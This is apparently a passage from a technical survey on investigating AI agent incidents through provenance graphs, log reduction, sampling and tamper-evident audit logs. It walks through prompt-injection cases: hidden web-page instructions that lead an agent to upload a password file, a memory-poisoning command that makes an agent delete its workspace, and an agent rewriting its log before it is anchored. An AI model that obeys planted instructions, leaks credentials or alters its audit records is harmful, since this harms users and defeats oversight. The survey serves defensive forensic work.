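In the survey's scheme, a "use" edge points from a step back to its earlier input, but a "trigger" edge points from the cause forward to the step. Software that looks for causes by following every edge in reverse will therefore go the wrong way at each "use" edge.

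The definitions are careful, but there is little evidence on how well anyone can apply them. No benchmark in the survey's catalogue tests the whole chain of relations. What counts as "support" also depends on how strong the evidence must be, so two investigators who set different thresholds will draw different graphs from the same records.

### Grading each edge

Once a graph is on the screen, a guessed edge looks just like a logged one. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, proposes labelling every dependency edge by how the investigator knows about it:

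- Observed: the ordinary trace shows the access, for instance a step that edits a named file.
- Declared: someone added logging to record reads and writes that the ordinary trace leaves out.
- Inferred: no record shows the access, so the edge rests on an assumption, which the graph should name. The weakest is that each step used every earlier one.

Wang and colleagues have a similar scheme but use "declared" for much weaker evidence, an agent's own statement about what it relied on. If a company combined graphs from tools that follow the two schemes, an agent's unsupported explanation could get the same grade as a purpose-built access log. This section uses GRADE's definitions.

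Even an observed edge shows only that the agent accessed information, not that the information led it to act. In one of GRADE's datasets, the trace didn't record which database read had led to a later write, so Zhao linked each important write to every earlier read. Even so, the observed graph for the median run had only 0.1 to 1.8 per cent of the possible edges, depending on the dataset. At those rates, a 100-step run would have roughly 5 to 90 of the 4,950 possible edges.

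A small graph can still have its edges in the wrong places. Zhao checked this by using the graphs to predict which runs would fail, then repeating the predictions with rewired graphs in which each step had the same number of causes but different ones. The planned statistical test could not distinguish the two sets of predictions in any of the six datasets. Good predictions from a provenance graph are therefore weak evidence that its individual edges are correct, and an investigation depends on those edges. The real edges may still be correct, since the test used only four summary measures of each graph, and the rewiring couldn't change two of them.

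GRADE's experiments also used one grade at a time, but an investigator's graph will nearly always mix grades. Until someone tests mixed graphs, it seems safer to show the grade of every edge on a path than to combine the grades into one confidence score.

Each edge should also link back to its original records. Wong and Chen's ExecWeave software stores the identifiers of the events behind each edge in its full graph, with the matching method and the first and last times. Its live view may drop the event identifiers to save memory, so investigators should export the full graph as evidence.

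### Finding edges in the agent's own log

Agent logs rarely record which earlier result a tool call used, but the call's arguments often reveal it. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that builds a graph from finished logs. The prototype collects the identifiers in each tool's response, such as filenames, web addresses and storage numbers, and draws an edge when one of them appears in a later call's arguments. It saves weaker matches, such as shared search terms, as candidates. A language model can then suggest changes, but the software rejects any that refer to missing nodes or put an effect before its cause. Exact matches, candidates and the model's changes remain distinguishable in the finished graph.

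The researchers demonstrated AgentTrails on a physics problem. The log listed the tool calls in order, while the graph showed several constants feeding into one calculation, whose result fed two more. They have also marked the 234 correct edges in ten logs by hand. They call the early results promising but give no accuracy figures, and they have not yet tested very long logs. AgentTrails is a sensible way to find leads for now, but its error rate is unknown.

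El Yadouni and Li's rule is stricter. It accepts an edge only if a value in the later call could have come from one earlier call and from nowhere else, such as the user's request or the tool's default settings. If the value has another possible origin, the rule marks the edge as "suspected". On the travel conversations, 92.8 per cent of the links it reported were right, and it found 94.3 per cent of the true ones, for a combined score of about 0.94, compared with 0.711 for neighbouring calls. An investigator should expect lower figures, because the rule is meant for turning repeated agent runs into fixed programs, and conversations made from templates are tidier than real work.

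Both methods can miss an instruction that the model rephrases. If the page contains the instruction "share the settings file" and the agent runs a command on `config.yaml`, there is no matching text. Hidden instructions are particularly likely to be missed this way because they may describe an action without including a filename or number for the agent to copy.

### Following files between processes

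Agent-Warden, the kernel software from Cui and colleagues, finds links that the agent's log can't contain. It attaches labels to the agent's process and passes them from a process to any new process it starts or file it writes, from a file to any process that reads it, and from a process that exits to its parent.

In the researchers' test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file, a second program renamed it, and a monitoring script that the agent had not started read it later. Langfuse records only the software that developers connect to it, so its trace stopped at the agent's own application. Agent-Warden rebuilt the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two storage methods and two types of machine. But the researchers had designed the chain themselves and checked each graph for the links they expected, so the test shows that the rules work as designed, but not how many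 needless links they would create on a busy laptop.

That number could be high. For example, a backup program that reads one labelled file receives the label and passes it to every file it writes afterwards. The software can also miss links, because labels disappear when the machine restarts or Linux drops a file's entry from memory. The software also doesn't follow network connections or files that a program maps into memory.

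For the bug fix, Agent-Warden could show that the upload program descended from the agent. It couldn't show the web page arriving or the file leaving, because both crossed the network. Its rules also cover only reads of labelled files, so the graph may not show the upload program opening the original `config.yaml`. The agent has its label from the start, so an action prompted by the page looks the same as one prompted by the ticket.

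### Searching for a particular kind of attack

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, try to combine an agent's setup and its activity in one graph, called Agent-BOM. The first layer holds the agent's model, standing instructions, tools and long-term memory. The second holds the inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and results of a run. Labels on the nodes and edges record facts such as whether a source is trusted and whether the user confirmed an action.

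The graph would be too large to read, so investigators search it with rules. Each rule has four parts: where to start, what to trace backwards, what to trace forwards, and which conditions the path must meet. The rule for tool misuse starts at a tool call with dangerous arguments, then traces back to check whether untrusted content shaped the call and forward to check whether the call changed anything outside the agent. It reports a violation only if both are true, so a dangerous command that the user typed would not match.

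Li and colleagues tested the rules on OpenClaw, an agent that can use files, email and long-term memory, with GPT-5 as its model. They staged four attacks covering all ten categories in OWASP's list of agent risks. In the first, an attacker sent the agent a command to delete its workspace, disguised as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it to long-term memory. When the agent later retrieved the memory, it ran the command. The graph linked the original message, the memory entry and the deletion, even though the attack spanned separate sessions.

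All four scenarios were attacks, so they don't show how often the rules would flag a harmless run as an attack. The researchers had to add their own logging inside OpenClaw to record how it assembled each prompt. If a product exposed only coarse logs, the graph would have gaps, and a single missing edge could make a rule miss an attack. The researchers also assume that nobody has tampered with the collected records.

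The reasoning nodes in Li and colleagues' graph need particular care, because Wang and colleagues class any edge that rests on a model's written reasoning as self-reported. The graph could therefore show a path from page to reasoning to decision to upload, but the middle links would depend on the model's own explanation.

Trust labels would considerably shorten the list of suspected causes in the bug-fix case. If the web page was the only untrusted input before the upload, it would be the only one left on the list. If the agent had opened two outside pages, both would stay on it. But a label reflects the company's view of the source and isn't evidence that the source affected the agent.

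### From the upload back to the web page

The investigator can now trace the leaked password back through the graph. The table assumes that the company's model gateway has an added log of each prompt's contents.

| Link, from effect to cause | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stored file ← upload program | Laptop's connection record and storage log, which probably describe the same transfer | Observed |
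| Upload program ← agent's tool call | Chain of parent processes | Observed |
| Tool call ← model's reply | Agent's log | Observed |
| Model's reply ← prompt that included the page | Gateway's added log | Declared |
| Model's choice to upload ← page's hidden instructions | No direct record | Inferred |
| Page in the prompt ← tool server's response | Same trace identifier and identical text | Observed |

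The inferred edge matters most. The surrounding records show that the instructions reached the model and that the model then generated a request for the upload, but not that the instructions led to the request. The edge is based on the assumption that the model was responding to the page and not to the ticket, the test script's output or the developer's request.

Matching text would strengthen the evidence that the page led to the upload. Suppose the upload command gives the file the note "for diagnosis", and the bucket's name appears in both the page and the project's own documentation. The agent could have taken the name from either, so that link would count as suspected under El Yadouni and Li's rule. If the note's wording appears only in the page, the command almost certainly derives from the page. It is possible but unlikely that the agent had already decided to upload the file and took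 only the wording from the page.

A replay would test the edge directly. The investigator restores the prompt from just before the upload and runs the step many times, using the same model version in an isolated system with a fake password. Half the runs use the original page, and half use a copy with only the hidden instructions removed. If the agent tries to upload the file in 17 of 20 runs with the instructions and in none of 20 without them, the instructions clearly make the upload far more likely. The true rate without them could still be as high as about 14 per cent, so more runs would be worthwhile if the finding might lead to a dispute. The investigator could also change the wording of the note in the page for a third set of runs, to see whether the command changes with it.

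Because a model can give different replies to the same prompt, a replay can't prove what happened inside the original run. But if the agent almost never uploads the file when replayed without the instructions, those instructions very probably led to the upload on 14 October. The investigator should record this result separately from the inferred edge, but GRADE has no label for it. According to Zhao, another system, EDGE, distinguishes links that researchers have confirmed by intervening in a run from links they have only observed. A company could add a similar "tested" grade.

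A replay may be impossible because the provider has withdrawn the model version or the company kept only part of the prompt. The company also can't edit the encrypted part of a compacted Codex history to remove the instructions. In these cases, investigators should leave the edge marked as inferred and write the assumption beside it.

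## Which records can be merged, summarised or dropped without losing evidence?

Investigators need the full prompt from just before the upload to replay it, and they need process, network and tool-server records that looked routine at the time to trace it back. Keeping all of these searchable for every agent run is expensive, so companies reduce what they keep. The table lists six ways to do this, from least to most lossy.

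| Technique | What disappears | Question an investigator can no longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Nothing | None, though searches may be slower |
| Storing repeated content once, under its hash | Duplicate copies | None, as long as the remaining copy survives |
| Merging repeated events | The exact time of each repeat | When exactly did the script read the file for the second time? |
| Replacing events with counts | The order, arguments and results of single events | Which of the 47 shell commands uploaded the file? |
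| Sampling | Everything about the events outside the sample | Did this agent upload anything on 14 October? |
| Filtering at the source | The event, before any system stores it | Did anything of this kind ever happen? |

A company can safely compress its only copy of a record or put it in hashed storage. Merging records is nearly as safe if it follows a strict rule. Keeping only counts or samples destroys evidence unless the complete originals are kept elsewhere, so a company should use counts and samples to decide which records analysts search, not to decide which records to keep.

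### Compression and hashed storage

An ordinary compression tool such as gzip preserves every byte, but software has to unpack the file before searching it. Some compressors avoid this by separating the wording that repeats from the values that change. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested one on traces from six of Alibaba's systems. It shrank them by a factor of 23 to 45, compared with 12 to 23 for the best of three existing log compressors, and analysts could still search the result. Agent runs will probably shrink less, because a model that picks its own next step will produce many more patterns than an ordinary service. In one hour, five Alibaba services produced between 79,000 and 147,000 traces each, and no service needed more than eight patterns to describe all of its traces. *DEHYDRATOR* (2025) applies compact encoding to provenance graphs instead of pruning them.

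Hashed storage suits agents better because full prompts repeat the same text. The software splits each prompt into messages, stores each distinct message once under its hash, and records the prompt as an ordered list of hashes. In the earlier example of 200 turns of 1,000 tokens, full prompts contain 20.1 million tokens, or about 80 MB at four bytes per token. Storing each message once takes 0.8 MB. The prompts contain 20,100 messages, including repeats, so the lists add 0.64 MB at 32 bytes per hash. The whole run takes about 1.4 MB, roughly a fifty-sixth of the original size, and an investigator can rebuild every prompt exactly.

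The software has to split each prompt into segments before hashing, because no two whole prompts match and hashing them whole would save no space. It also has to keep a separate record of each model call, with its time and step, because the investigator needs to know which calls included the web page as well as what the page contained. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording the source and hash of each segment of the context, plus hashes of rule files, tool descriptions and recalled memories. With those, an investigator could find the step where the hidden instructions entered the prompt and the step where compaction removed them.

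Replacing text with a hash loses evidence, because investigators can't recover an unknown command from the hash. The fingerprints in the IETF draft have this limitation, and so does the approach in *Clawed and Dangerous*, which proposes hashing a tool's parameters and outputs instead of logging them. The paper argues that this keeps runs auditable while protecting privacy, but for an investigation it is much closer to filtering than to hashed storage.

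### When two events can become one

*High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2016) explains when software can merge repeated events in an operating-system log without changing the result of a trace. Two events can be merged only if they are of the same type, they connect the same two items, such as one process and one file, and nothing between them changes what depends on what. The merged event lasts from the start of the first to the end of the second.

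For two reads of a file, the software makes two checks:

- Did anything write to the file between the ends of the two reads?
- Did the process that read the file pass anything on between the starts of the two reads, for instance by writing to another file or sending data?

If the answer to either question is yes, both reads stay. The table shows the test script rereading `config.yaml`, first with nothing between the reads and then after a write by another program.

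| Time | No write in between | A write in between |
|---|---|---|
| 09:31:21 | Script reads the file | Script reads the file |
| 09:31:22 | Script reads the file | Code formatter writes to the file |
| 09:31:23 | Script reads the file | Script reads the file |
| Safe result | One read, from 09:31:21 to 09:31:23 | Two reads and one write |

Without the write, the script received the same content each time, so the investigator learns no more about dependencies from three records than from one. With the write, if software merged the reads into one lasting from 09:31:21 to 09:31:23, a trace back from the first read would wrongly include the formatter, which had not yet touched the file. If the software instead deleted the second read as a duplicate, a trace back from anything the script did later would miss the formatter.

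The rule also depends on a complete log. If the formatter changed the file in a way that the operating-system log doesn't capture, the log would show two reads with nothing in between, and the software would merge them.

The same reasoning applies to tool calls. Two requests for ticket 4127 may look identical in the agent's log, but someone could have edited the ticket between them. Software can check this by comparing hashes of the two responses. Even if the hashes match, the agent has usually sent a prompt to the model between the requests. Under Xu and colleagues' rule, that counts as passing information on, so few reads from different steps of an agent run would merge.

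### What happened when researchers tried it

Xu and colleagues tested their rule on more than 10 billion events, collected over a month from 31 computers in a corporate research laboratory. It removed 56 per cent of the data on average. A looser method for bursts of activity raised this to 70 per cent. Dropping events for special system files and for temporary files that only one process had touched raised it to 77 per cent.

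The researchers checked for lost evidence by tracing back from four staged attacks and six ordinary tasks, then from 20,000 randomly chosen events. With the strict rule, every trace showed the same connections as the full log. The burst method added false connections to 45 of the 20,000 traces. For comparison, the researchers also merged similar events within ten seconds of each other without checking what happened in between. This added false connections to 2,778 traces, about 14 per cent, and saved less space than the strict rule.

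The burst method can lose evidence about agents because it ignores the order of events within a burst. It applies to any process with more than 20 events in five seconds, a threshold that a test script opening hundreds of files would easily exceed. The investigator might then be unable to tell whether the script read a password before or after it wrote to a particular file.

Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis*, argued that Xu and colleagues' rule keeps too much. If a program alternates between reading file A and writing to file B, the rule merges nothing, because there is a write between every two reads. But if A never changes, the later reads bring in nothing new. Hossain and colleagues' "full dependence" method merges these reads by checking the wider graph for changes to A. Their "source dependence" method keeps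 only the links back to original sources, such as a network connection or a file that existed before logging began. Investigators can still find where an attack entered and what it affected, but the method can change the path shown between the two.

Across five sets of logs, full dependence reduced the number of events by an average factor of 7 and source dependence by 9.2, compared with 1.8 for Xu and colleagues' rule on the same data. Slides from the researchers' conference talk, *Dependency-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis*, show a preliminary 70-fold reduction on a Linux log of 800 million events. All the methods merge only reads, writes and the loading of program files. They keep process starts, deletions and renames, which helps investigators connect an upload program to an agent.

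Hossain and colleagues checked whether the reductions lost evidence, using five attacks that a red team staged for DARPA, the US defence research agency. They traced forward and backward through the data and found the same processes, files and connections with and without the reductions. They also repeated an earlier investigation of eight attack campaigns and again identified 174 of the 176 items that the red team considered relevant.

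Michael, Mink and colleagues (2020), in *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs*, objected that tests like these show only that an analyst could answer the chosen question. They rebuilt the methods, ran six known exploits and counted how many events specific to each attack survived. They also tested garbage collection, which removes records of items that no longer exist, and their own method, LogApprox.

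| Method | Reduction on one DARPA log | Attack events kept, across six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' strict rule | 1.3 times | 100% |
| Garbage collection | 1.6 times | 96–99% |
| LogApprox | 2.9 times | 100% |
| Hossain and colleagues' full dependence | 6.6 times | 7–94% for the two Hossain methods |
| Hossain and colleagues' source dependence | 11.2 times | 7–94% for the two Hossain methods |

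These results make Hossain and colleagues' methods look worse than they are. A trace can reach every process and file in an attack even if most of the individual reads and writes have been deleted, which is what the methods are meant to ensure. The score also favours Xu and colleagues, because it counts only events that their rule would keep. But a company needs the deleted events if it wants to show how often a program read a password file, or over what period. All five methods lose evidence by the study's strictest measure, which treats every deleted event as a possible loss.

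LogApprox can remove evidence needed to investigate the leaked password. It replaces similar file names with a pattern, so if a process regularly reads both `config.yaml` and `config-ci.yaml`, the log could record both as `config*.yaml`. If only one of those files contains the real password, the investigator can no longer tell whether the process read it.

Garbage collection could discard nearly all the records of an agent's run, because the files and processes inside the agent's sandbox cease to exist when the platform deletes it. Michael and colleagues warn that the method may also delete records of stolen data leaving a machine, because network connections are short-lived too.

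Recent security tools still use these ideas. *ProHunter* (2026) drops a repeated event only if the item involved has not changed since the last identical event. It reduced four DARPA datasets by factors ranging from about 3 to 23, so a company can't predict its own reduction from someone else's average. *CLIProv* (2025) removes repeated connection attempts, intermediate directory steps and temporary files. Removing these could hide an agent's change of method after a blocked download, or a script that the agent wrote, ran and deleted. A review in *OMNISEC* (2025) compares reduction methods by lost nodes and edges as well as by space saved, which is a better basis for choosing a method than the reduction ratio alone.

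The methods were designed for ordinary programs, and some of their assumptions don't fit agents. Hossain and colleagues treat everything a program reads from one network address and port within about ten minutes as a single source. That is reasonable for a browser downloading a page, but an agent may receive dozens of model replies over one connection in that time, each requesting a different action. After merging, investigators could see from the operating-system log that the agent had contacted the model, but not which reply came before a given upload. They would have to get that from the agent's own log, so a company shouldn't merge or thin out both logs.

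### Replacing events with counts

A count such as "47 shell calls, 46 successful" takes up almost no space and is enough to show that an agent is busy or that a tool has started failing. It doesn't show what the commands were, whether one of them uploaded a file, or whether the upload came before or after the agent loaded the web page. According to Wang and colleagues, records of whole runs support a coarse audit, but enforcing safety rules requires records of individual tool calls and their parameters.

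Counts are still useful alongside the full records. If the agent's software counted 47 calls but the archive holds 46, the investigator knows one is missing.

### Why a 1 per cent sample misses attacks

Sampling works well for measuring performance. According to OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, a sample of 1 per cent or less often represents the rest of a busy system's data very accurately. Suppose agents make a million tool calls a day and 2 per cent fail. A random 1 per cent sample contains 10,000 calls, and its failure rate will usually be between 1.7 and 2.3 per cent, which is precise enough to show whether failures have doubled.

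Someone investigating the leaked password needs one particular upload, and a 1 per cent sample would miss it 99 times in 100. Even with ten malicious events a day, the sample would contain none of them on about nine days in ten (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). To have a 95 per cent chance of keeping one decisive event, the company would have to keep 95 per cent of all events.

Sampling is far less likely to preserve all the evidence when an investigation needs several records. If software samples five essential events independently at 1 per cent, the chance of keeping all five is one in ten billion. OpenTelemetry's usual method avoids this by using the trace identifier to keep or drop each trace as a whole. But a run with three prompts usually has three traces, and the chance of keeping all three at the same rate is one in a million. The storage service's log contains no trace identifier, so this method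 can't keep or drop its records along with the matching trace.

Random sampling at the start of a request is a poor choice even for finding faults. *Gleaner* (2026) points out that it mostly keeps common, healthy traces and is likely to discard the rare ones that engineers need.

### Choosing whole runs after they finish

A better method is tail sampling, in which software decides whether to keep a trace only after the trace is complete. It can then keep every trace that contains an error, an unusual delay or a call to a particular tool. Applied to whole agent runs, this would preserve a suspicious action and the steps before it.

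The weakness of tail sampling is that someone has to know what a suspicious run looks like by the time it ends. The bug-fix run had no errors, took a normal time and reported success. A rule that looked for errors and delays would have dropped it, and the security team might not hear about the leaked password for weeks. *Gleaner* finds that existing tail samplers rely almost entirely on coarse information about each span, which makes such misses more likely.

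There is good evidence that people need data that nobody marked as interesting. Huang and colleagues found that, over 30 days in which Alibaba combined sampling at the start of requests with tail sampling, 27.17 per cent of the traces engineers looked up were missing. On 25 March, for example, analysts needed particular requests from 21 March that they could not have identified in advance. These engineers were diagnosing ordinary software, and it should be harder still to choose which records to keep when an attacker is trying to look normal.

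Tail sampling is also difficult in practice for agent runs because the sampler has to hold each run's records until the run ends. According to OpenTelemetry, this can take dozens or even hundreds of machines for large systems. A coding session may sit idle for hours, and a run that someone kills may never send a final event. Under heavy load, a tail sampler may fall back on a simpler method, so its coverage could be worst when a swarm of agents is most active.

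Two newer approaches keep part of what sampling would drop. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) selects individual spans rather than whole traces. This keeps valuable steps from more runs, but it could drop the span for the web page and keep the one for the upload. Huang and colleagues' Mint keeps an outline of every trace and the full values only for selected ones. In tests, it reduced storage to 2.7 per cent of the original and could return at least an outline for every trace that users looked up. In the bug-fix run, an outline would show a shell command and where it occurred, but probably not the name of the file or the bucket.

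Normal runs are also worth keeping for comparison. In Huang and colleagues' fault-finding tests, methods that compare faulty traces with normal ones found the right cause about 50 per cent of the time with Mint's outlines and about 25 per cent with ordinary sampling. Similarly, a security team that keeps only suspicious runs can't check whether its agents often upload configuration files.

The record should include the reason a run was kept, whatever the sampling method. According to *Enabling Multi-Dimensional Distributed Trace Comparison with Contrast* (2026), tracing systems typically discard that reason after choosing which runs to keep. Without it, an analyst who finds errors in 500 of 1,000 stored runs might conclude that half of all runs fail, when the sampler was set to keep failed runs.

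### Filtering at the source

A filter at the source drops records before they reach storage. This saves the most network traffic and processing, but investigators cannot recover a record dropped by mistake. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* warns against logging only errors, because doing so makes the full sequence of events harder to reconstruct. In the bug-fix case, every step succeeded, so an errors-only filter would remove every record that links the web page to the upload.

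Some filtering is sensible, since a company may not want passwords in its logs and gains little from recording the same health check every second. The filter should at least count what it drops under each rule and record when the rules change. An investigator can then tell whether the agent opened no files or the company stopped recording opened files on 3 October.

### A small index and complete originals

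A company can get much of the benefit of reduction without deleting anything by storing its records at two levels:

1. The collector writes the complete original record to cheap storage and notes its location and hash.
2. It writes a short index entry to the SIEM with the main normalised fields, plus that location and hash.
3. Analysts and detection rules search the index.
4. When an entry matters, the investigator opens the original and checks that its hash still matches.

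The order of the first two steps matters because if the collector writes the index entry first and then crashes, the entry will point to a record that doesn't exist.

The MCP server from Qlik, a data analysis software company, produces summaries that can be traced to the original events. It publishes an event for each tool call, with the tool's name, the time taken and any error. After five calls by default, or after a timeout, it also publishes a combined event with the number of calls, their total duration and the identifiers of the individual events. An analyst who notices an unusual total can use those identifiers to find the calls behind it.

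However, the combined event holds little detail and serves mainly as an index to the individual events. It doesn't name the tools, so a search for a particular tool has to use the individual events. In Qlik's example, five calls took 1,245 milliseconds in total, which could mean five ordinary calls or one very slow one. The combined event also doesn't save space by itself, because five calls now produce six events. A company saves only if it moves the individual events to cheaper storage, and the links are useful only while it keeps those events. Even the individual events have no field for the tool's arguments, so an investigator would need another source to see exactly what the agent requested.

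*LEDGER* (2026) applies a similar structure to single sessions. It runs beside an unmodified agent, saves the messages, tool calls and files as trace records, and builds a graph of the work and its evidence on top of them. A reviewer can read the graph first and open the underlying records when a claim needs checking.

The savings can be large. Suppose a company keeps a million events a day for a year, with 20 KB for each original and 0.5 KB for each index entry. Searchable storage costs $0.50 per GB a month, about the price Huang and colleagues use, and archive storage costs an assumed $0.02.

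| Design | Searchable | Archive | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything searchable | 7,300 GB | None | $3,650 |
| Index and archive | 183 GB | 7,300 GB | $237 |

The two-level design costs about a fifteenth as much, excluding retrieval fees. At this size, the difference is about $3,400 a month, which a company could reasonably pay to save its investigators time. With a hundred times as many events, the difference would be about $341,000 a month, which few security teams could justify.

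The cheaper design makes retrieval slower, and the delay depends on the question. Opening the 120 or so original records of one typical run means fetching about 2.4 MB, which is quick unless the archive takes hours to release files. Searching every original for the phrase "for diagnosis" means reading 7,300 GB, which takes about two hours at 1 GB per second. If the index first narrows the search to one day, the same search reads 20 GB and takes about 20 seconds. Investigators also often need to know which other runs received the malicious page. If the index includes content hashes, searching for the page's hash immediately finds every run that received an identical copy.

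Searches can be slow even when every record is kept searchable. Michael and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple traces through full system logs could take days. Hossain and colleagues' reduced graph of 72 million events took up 111 MB of memory, and a backward and a forward trace together averaged about one millisecond. A reduced graph like this would make a good index to the original records. An investigator could use it to find the likely path quickly, then check each step against the originals. Events removed by merging would still be in the archive, so a merging mistake would slow the investigation without destroying evidence.

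A company can also keep the latest month fully searchable, which adds about $300 a month in the example, and rely on the index for anything older. This would speed up investigations of leaks noticed within days, but not of those that stay hidden. According to an industry report cited by Xu and colleagues, attackers in 2014 went unnoticed for an average of 188 days, so many investigations would still have to start from the index.

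## How are the records kept trustworthy, private and available for long enough?

In two-level storage, each index entry holds the hash of its original record, so an investigator can check whether the original has changed. The check is useless if whoever altered the original could also replace the hash. Normalised records are also harder to check because they differ from their originals by design. If the two show different approvers for the upload, the investigator has to find out whether a parser, an analyst or an attacker caused the difference.

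### A history for each normalised record

A company can settle such questions by keeping a history of each normalised record and adding an entry for every change. The history below is an invented example for the storage service's record of the upload.

| Date | Change | Made by | What the entry keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Creates the normalised record | Parser, storage-map 2.0 | Source, location and hash of the original line |
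| 3 November | Links the record to session s-81 as a probable match | Analyst | The agent's record, the method and the time window |
| 10 November | Corrects the activity field | Parser, storage-map 2.1 | Old and new values |
| 17 November | Replaces the network address with a code | Privacy software | The field and the rule, without the old value |

To test the record, the investigator checks the original's hash, runs version 2.0 of the mapping on it, applies the later changes in order and compares the result with the record in the SIEM. If they differ, either the software has a fault or someone changed the record without adding an entry to the history. For this test to work, the company has to keep its old parsers and protect the history as carefully as the originals.

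### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash chain can protect original records or history entries. It gives each record a link that depends on everything before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, h_i is its link and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so the example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous link by 7, adds a number standing for the record's text and keeps the last three digits. The starting value, h_0, is 1. After the run, someone edits the second record to say that the developer approved the upload, which changes its number from 250 to 725.

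| Record | Number | Stored link | Link recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server returns the web page | 412 | 419 | 419 |
| A rule approves the upload | 250, edited to 725 | 183 | 658 |
| The upload finishes | 638 | 919 | 244 |

An investigator who recomputes the chain gets 658 where the log has 183, which exposes the edit. The third link changes too, although nobody touched the third record. It is easy to find another text that gives 183 with the toy function, but nobody knows a practical way to find another text that gives the same SHA-256 hash.

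### What the chain misses

The formula contains no secret, so an attacker who controls the whole log can replace 183 and 919 with 658 and 244, and the altered chain will verify. An attacker can also delete the third record and its link, which leaves a shorter chain that also verifies.

Anchoring exposes both. The company regularly sends the latest link to a place the attacker can't change, such as an outside timestamping service. An investigator who has the outside copy of 919 will see that the log no longer leads to it. The anchor can't restore the missing record, so the company also needs a copy of the records.

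Anchoring doesn't protect records that the attacker changes before the next anchor. In the bug-fix run, only 83 seconds passed between the web page's arrival and the start of the upload. If the laptop anchored its log every 100 seconds, the whole attack could fall between two anchors, and the hidden instructions could have included rewriting the log before the second. Claude Code's default of sending events to a collector every five seconds would leave the agent much less time to do this. The collector's storage should let the laptop add records but not change or delete them, because the agent can delete any files there that the developer's account can.

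A chain still passes verification when the software invents or omits a record, as happened in Dai and colleagues' tests. Investigators therefore also need an independent source, such as the storage service's log.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these protections with a record format for agents. Each event has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources and environment behind it, the versions of the code, and any agent that delegated the task. For the leaked password, one event could hold the upload command, the rule that allowed it and the hash of the web page.

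The recorder protects events in four steps:

1. It stores the full content separately and puts the content's hash in a small event record.
2. It adds the hash of the previous event record, which forms a chain.
3. After every 100 events, it combines their hashes in a Merkle tree. The software hashes the event hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value, the root, remains.
4. It hashes that root together with the previous batch's value and publishes the result on a public blockchain.

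The tree lets a company prove that one event belongs to a batch of 100 without revealing the other 99. The proof takes seven hashes, or 224 bytes, because seven rounds of pairing reduce 100 values to one. The links between batches expose the removal of a whole batch.

The researchers tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. In the last test, they created a second, internally consistent version of the log.

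| Tampering | Detected with the chain alone | With Merkle batches | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Substitute a consistent second version | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed changes to the final event because each record holds only the previous record's hash, so no later record held the final event's hash. Merkle batches detected these changes, but the 10,000 events divided exactly into batches of 100, so the final event was in a complete batch. A real log will often end partway through a batch, and its last event won't have that protection until the batch is complete.

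The bottom row best shows what would happen with a capable attacker. The first three tests assume that someone changes the log but leaves the later hashes alone. Anyone able to rewrite the log would probably recompute those hashes too, and then only anchoring would detect the change.

Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging. The event that closed each batch took about 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare and sign the blockchain transaction. These delays are negligible for an agent that waits seconds for each model reply. Each event needed 512 bytes instead of 272. The events were synthetic, but a replay of 38 events from real SWE-agent runs showed a similar pattern.

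Anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network and assumed the fees. At the lower price, a company with a million events a day would pay about $8,400 a year. Anchoring events in batches of 1,000 would reduce that to about $840 a year but leave more events unprotected at any moment.

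Most companies probably don't need a blockchain for this. The researchers consider a hash chain enough for internal audits if it is kept in write-once storage, which nobody can alter. A timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper for two companies that have already agreed to trust it. The public blockchain is useful when companies have a dispute and haven't already agreed on a neutral party. The study did not test the alternatives against each other.

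Separate fields also made searching easier. A text search for the policy check in a staged attack returned 79 events, only one of them relevant, while a search of the policy field returned only the relevant event. The researchers planted the attack and wrote the queries, so an investigator who doesn't know what to look for would probably benefit less.

Bindschaedler and colleagues don't aim to guarantee that the log is complete. If an action bypasses the recorder, the log has no sign of it. They suggest running the recorder in protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which code is running, but they haven't built this. A company could also delay its anchors to gain time to change the records, so someone outside the company has to watch for late anchors.

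### The IETF draft's protections

Sharif's draft also stores the previous record's hash in each new one. Software puts each record in a standard layout before hashing it, so that a change in spacing doesn't look like tampering. A session should end with a closing record that holds the number of records and a combined hash of the chain. If the closing record is missing, the agent may have crashed or someone may have deleted the last records.

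Because each session starts a new chain, an attacker can delete a whole session without breaking a link in any other. Agent Flight Recorder avoids this gap by linking its batches. The draft recommends but does not require a second, append-only store controlled by someone other than the agent's operator, with the two stores compared hourly or daily. This is probably the draft's most useful protection.

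Signatures are also optional. By default, the agent signs with its own key, so an attacker who takes over the agent may be able to sign false records. The draft recommends a separate recorder with its own key for agents in the top three of its five trust levels. It estimates that each signed record takes about 2 milliseconds and an outside timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, though companies can request one timestamp for a batch of records.

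Under the draft, a company that has to erase a record replaces it with a "tombstone" that keeps the identifier, the time and the original hash, and gives a reason for the deletion. The next record's link no longer matches the new content, so the checking software accepts the stored hash instead. An attacker could exploit this by replacing the record of the upload with a tombstone marked as a privacy request. The original signature remains but covers text that no longer exists. Investigators should therefore ask for the erasure request itself, from a system that the agent's operator can't edit.

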